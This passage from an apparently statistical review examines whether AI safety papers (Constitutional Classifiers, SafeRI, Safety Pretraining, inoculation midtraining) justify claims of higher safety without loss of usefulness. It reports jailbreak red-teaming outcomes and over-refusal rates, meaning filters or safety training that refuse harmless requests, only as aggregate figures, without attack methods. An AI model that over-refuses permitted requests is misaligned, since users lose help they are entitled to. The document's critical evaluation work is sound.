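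The paper's best-known safety result and its 0.38-point increase come from different versions of the system, so they can't be combined to describe one system. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype and never found one jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point increase belongs to a later version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks.

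Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week attacking a system with the filters. Four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them by using a single jailbreak for all eight. Results from a fixed set of prompts could not have predicted how long the filters would withstand these attacks.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the filters flagged only 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic. The filters ran in "shadow" mode, judging the traffic without blocking it.

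This refusal rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the paper's own table for its implementation of the previous design. The paper compares it with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of almost nine tenths, but that figure comes from a different model, different traffic and filters for a different range of subjects. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

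The main text does not report the number of queries or a confidence interval. With independent samples, about 245,000 queries per system would give 90% power to distinguish a rate of 0.073% from one of 0.050%. A popular service may well handle that many queries in a month, so the evidence could be strong, but readers cannot check.

The safety evidence is weaker than it appears. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous design and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. The rate per query fell by almost three quarters, but if the two designs were equally vulnerable, the new one would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. Queries from one tester also tend to resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further.

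The usefulness result may rest on a huge sample while the safety comparison rests on 14 events, which is the reverse of the usual situation. The difference comes from the comparator, because showing that good filters are better than other good filters takes far more testing than showing that they are better than no filters. The clearest gain in the paper is in computation, which fell by a factor of about 40 compared with one of the intermediate designs.

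### SafeRI

Some safety methods always change a model's behaviour, even when its answer would have been safe anyway. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this in models that read both text and images. A small detector checks each answer as the model writes it and switches on a safety module only when the answer seems about to become harmful.

On the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, the average of five safety benchmarks rose from 86.56 to 88.88, and the average of three general benchmarks fell from 67.85 to 67.64. The paper sets no margin and runs no test on either change, but it repeats the training three times and reports a standard deviation of 0.59 points for the general score. With only three runs, that standard deviation gives a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +1.3 points for the change in the general score.

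This interval is just inside a 2-point margin, but it covers only variation between training runs. Adding the uncertainty from the choice of questions would widen it, possibly past −2. Calculating the wider interval requires results for each question.

The averages also hide larger changes. The table shows each model's change in points. MM-Vet, one of the three general benchmarks, consists of open-ended questions about images. XSTest scores a model on answering 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and refusing 200 harmful prompts.

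| Model | Safety average | General average | MM-Vet | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.32 | −0.21 | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.71 | −1.47 | −2.27 | −1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.16 | +1.16 | −4.62 | +1.72 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | +0.78 | −0.52 | −2.90 | −4.06 |

MM-Vet scores fell on all four models. The smallest model lost 4.6 points, but the general average doesn't show this loss because the model's score on another benchmark, MMBench, rose by 9.0 points. It is not obvious how a method that is supposed to leave ordinary answers alone could produce such a gain, so the scoring is worth checking.

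Two of the five safety benchmarks, XSTest and MSSBench, penalise over-refusal as well as harmful answers, but they count only towards the safety average. On the Llama model, the XSTest score fell by 4 points while the safety average rose. The combined XSTest score does not show whether the model refused more harmless prompts or answered more harmful ones. With separate scores for harmless and harmful prompts, the paper could have treated over-refusal as a usefulness endpoint.

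Ma and colleagues also chose settings by their results on the benchmarks they report. They tried three values for how long the safety module stays on and kept the middle one, which had the best scores. The shortest setting would have lowered the general average by 2.85 points, to 65.00, a larger loss than with the middle setting. Intervening for less time should lower scores less, so this odd result suggests that the scores can move by two or three points for reasons unrelated to how much the method interferes. Because of the winner's curse, the loss on new questions is probably larger than reported.

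The safety gain is uncertain against a persistent attacker. In a separate test, an automated attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 25.31% of requests without SafeRI and 24.06% with it. These percentages are consistent with 320 requests, which would mean 81 successes without SafeRI and 77 with it. Even if SafeRI stopped four attacks that had succeeded without it and allowed no new ones, the difference would not be statistically significant.

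Human checks of the scoring were also weaker than they appear. Reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on all 100 answers they examined, but they could see the judge's label while deciding.

The paper's comparison with other methods is much more convincing. On the 9B model, leaving the same safety module on all the time lowered the general average by 7.4 points, and a common form of preference training lowered it by 22.9. SafeRI lowered the average less than either method on every model. The claim that SafeRI reduces usefulness much less than leaving the module on is therefore well supported, but the claim that it causes no meaningful loss of usefulness is not.

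### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) build safety into the first stage of training, when a model learns from web text. They rewrite harmful pages as educational material, add examples of refusals and moral lessons, and tag harmful passages with a warning marker. They claim in the abstract that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with "no performance degradation".

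Both percentages were measured after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. Before that further training, jailbreaks almost never succeeded on any version that had received ordinary safety training. The claim is therefore about how well safety persists through later training, which is useful but narrower than the abstract suggests.

The table shows the safety and usefulness results side by side, in percent. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is one of the nine tests in the average.

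| Training data | Jailbreak success | Average of nine tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 7.0 |
| Safest pages only | 43.8 | 42.7 | 5.7 |
| Plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 | 4.7 |
| Plus warning markers | 8.4 | – | – |

The paper's table of usefulness scores omits the model with warning markers, which had the 8.4% jailbreak rate. Among the versions with usefulness scores, the safest had a jailbreak rate of 20.0%. That is still a large improvement, but the abstract's claim about safety and usefulness combines the safety of one model with the usefulness of others.

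The version with refusals and moral lessons averages 0.1 points higher than raw web text, but its GSM8K score is 4.7% instead of 7.0%, which is about a third fewer correct answers. If the test used all 1,319 problems in the standard set, even an unpaired interval puts the loss between about 0.5 and 4.1 points. One drop of that size among nine benchmarks could be luck, but these data are not enough to rule out a real loss, as a claim of no degradation requires.

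Several of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. The model trained on raw web text scored 27.4% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%, and 18.8% on a five-choice test of common sense, where guessing gets 20%. Scores this close to chance have little room to fall, so a non-inferiority test has the same problem here as on a saturated benchmark, where scores are near the maximum. Easier questions would have suited a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

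The paper's introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness. The test of 300 harmless prompts is too small to settle which statement is right. If two models disagreed on 12% of the prompts and refused equally often overall, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their refusal rates would extend almost 4 percentage points either way.

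### A paper that reports where its method fails

O'Brien, Young and colleagues make a more cautious joint claim in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Their training data mixed harmful advice with harmless traits, such as answering in German. They wanted the model to pick up only the harmless traits, so they first taught it that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special setting marked by an invented word. Outside that setting, harmful advice fell by an average of 31.5 points, and the harmless traits carried over to varying degrees.

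The error bars cover five datasets, but four are restyled versions of the fifth with the same user questions, so together they provide less independent evidence than five separate datasets would. The paper also sets no margin for how much of a harmless trait the model may lose. But the abstract says that a simpler existing method did at least as well and that the results depend on the training configuration. The paper also reports that the success with a 120-billion-parameter model did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. The abstract alone would not lead a reader to overestimate the method, unlike the abstracts of most of the papers above.

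### The claims side by side

| Paper | Margin for the loss | Uncertainty of the loss | Do both halves describe one system? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | None for the main test; limits for tuning | Unpaired error bars | Yes for the automated tests, no for the 3,000 hours of attacks | Far fewer jailbreaks on ten questions, with up to about 0.6 points more refusals overall and more in chemistry |
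| Cunningham and colleagues | None | None in the main text | Yes | Very few refusals at much lower cost; safer than the previous design is likely but not shown |
| Ma and colleagues | None | Spread over three training runs | Yes | Higher safety scores, with much less loss than from leaving the module on |
| Maini and colleagues | None | None in the table of scores | No | Safety that survives later training better; usefulness of the safest version unknown |

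None of the four describes a registered plan for its joint claim. The two studies from earlier sections that came closest to the standard did not meet it either. Yuan's preference-training study had a margin and two kinds of interval but no safety endpoint, and Afrasyab's clinical prompting study measured both safety and usefulness but set no margin.

Combining results from different systems is a more serious problem than the missing margins. A reader who has an interval can apply their own margin, but they can't work out from the published numbers how useful the safest version of a model was if nobody reported it.

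### Comparing one developer's figures with another's

Developers of the most capable models publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. These results are hard to compare because developers use different tests, judges and limits on how many attempts an attacker gets. *EvalSafetyGap*, which reviewed 373 studies, found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to the leading models.

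The number of attempts alone can change a result considerably. In the SafeRI experiment, 20.00% of the attacks on the unprotected model succeeded on the first attempt and 25.31% succeeded within ten. If one company reports the first figure and another reports the second, the same model looks safer in the first company's report.

*EvalSafetyGap* treats a system card as good evidence of the procedure a developer followed, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another. The same rule is sensible for claims that a model is both safer and no less useful. A harmful-answer rate from one card and an over-refusal rate from another do not make a comparison, even when both are accurate. The review also cites the EU AI Act and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as reasons to want evaluation evidence that outsiders can interpret.

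Usefulness scores also have a saturation problem. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a 2026 study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old.

### Medicine's own record

Medicine has also been slow to adopt these standards. Fewer than a quarter of the 1990s equivalence claims that Pater described rested on a proper test against a stated boundary. The compression audit's result of none in 16 is worse, but it comes from a field that started making such claims only recently. The medical papers appeared about a decade before the first CONSORT checklist for non-inferiority trials.

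Stating a margin does not guarantee that a claim of non-inferiority is sound. The great majority of the trials that Mo and colleagues reviewed concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior. Researchers may be good at choosing treatments to test, but generous margins and careless trials would produce the same high success rate. If AI papers begin to state margins, readers should expect some to be wide enough to make success easy, and should examine the reason for a margin as closely as the result.

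### When current practice is good enough

Researchers can defend current practice on the grounds that the effects are often large, the field moves quickly, and careful statistical work takes time and money. Each argument is partly right.

Large effects make formal tests unnecessary, but this applies mostly to safety claims. A fall in jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% would hold up under almost any reanalysis. The same reasoning applies to usefulness when a paper compares two losses of very different sizes, as SafeRI does with the always-on module. It cannot support a claim that a loss is negligible, because the claimed effect is then small.

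Researchers who need to publish quickly have good reason not to wait for a journal to review their plan, but they still have time to include a paired interval, which takes minutes to calculate once the models have answered the questions. Writing down a margin need not take long either. Sharma and colleagues had already chosen limits for tuning their filters and could have registered similar ones for the final test.

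The amount of data needed depends heavily on how small an increase in refusals an evaluation must demonstrate. If a filter raises the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, about 1,000 conversations give a 90% chance of showing that the increase is below 1 point. Showing that it is below half a point takes about 28,000. A company with millions of users can collect even the larger number. Per-question results are also easy to release. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* puts the size of such a file at a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions, although private conversations and harmful answers would need restricted access.

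Repeating a training run can be expensive. Maini and colleagues used hundreds of billions of tokens, and few university groups could afford to train every version of the model five times. One run per version is therefore reasonable. The results can support claims about those particular models, and other groups can test whether the recipe works again.

Developers can also reasonably act on weaker evidence when a decision is easy to reverse. A company that can change a filter's threshold in a day loses little by releasing the filter, checking its logs to see how often it refuses, and adjusting the threshold. This works less well for answers that have become slightly worse, since users may not notice or complain. It does not work at all for a method like Safety Pretraining, where undoing a mistake means retraining the model from scratch.
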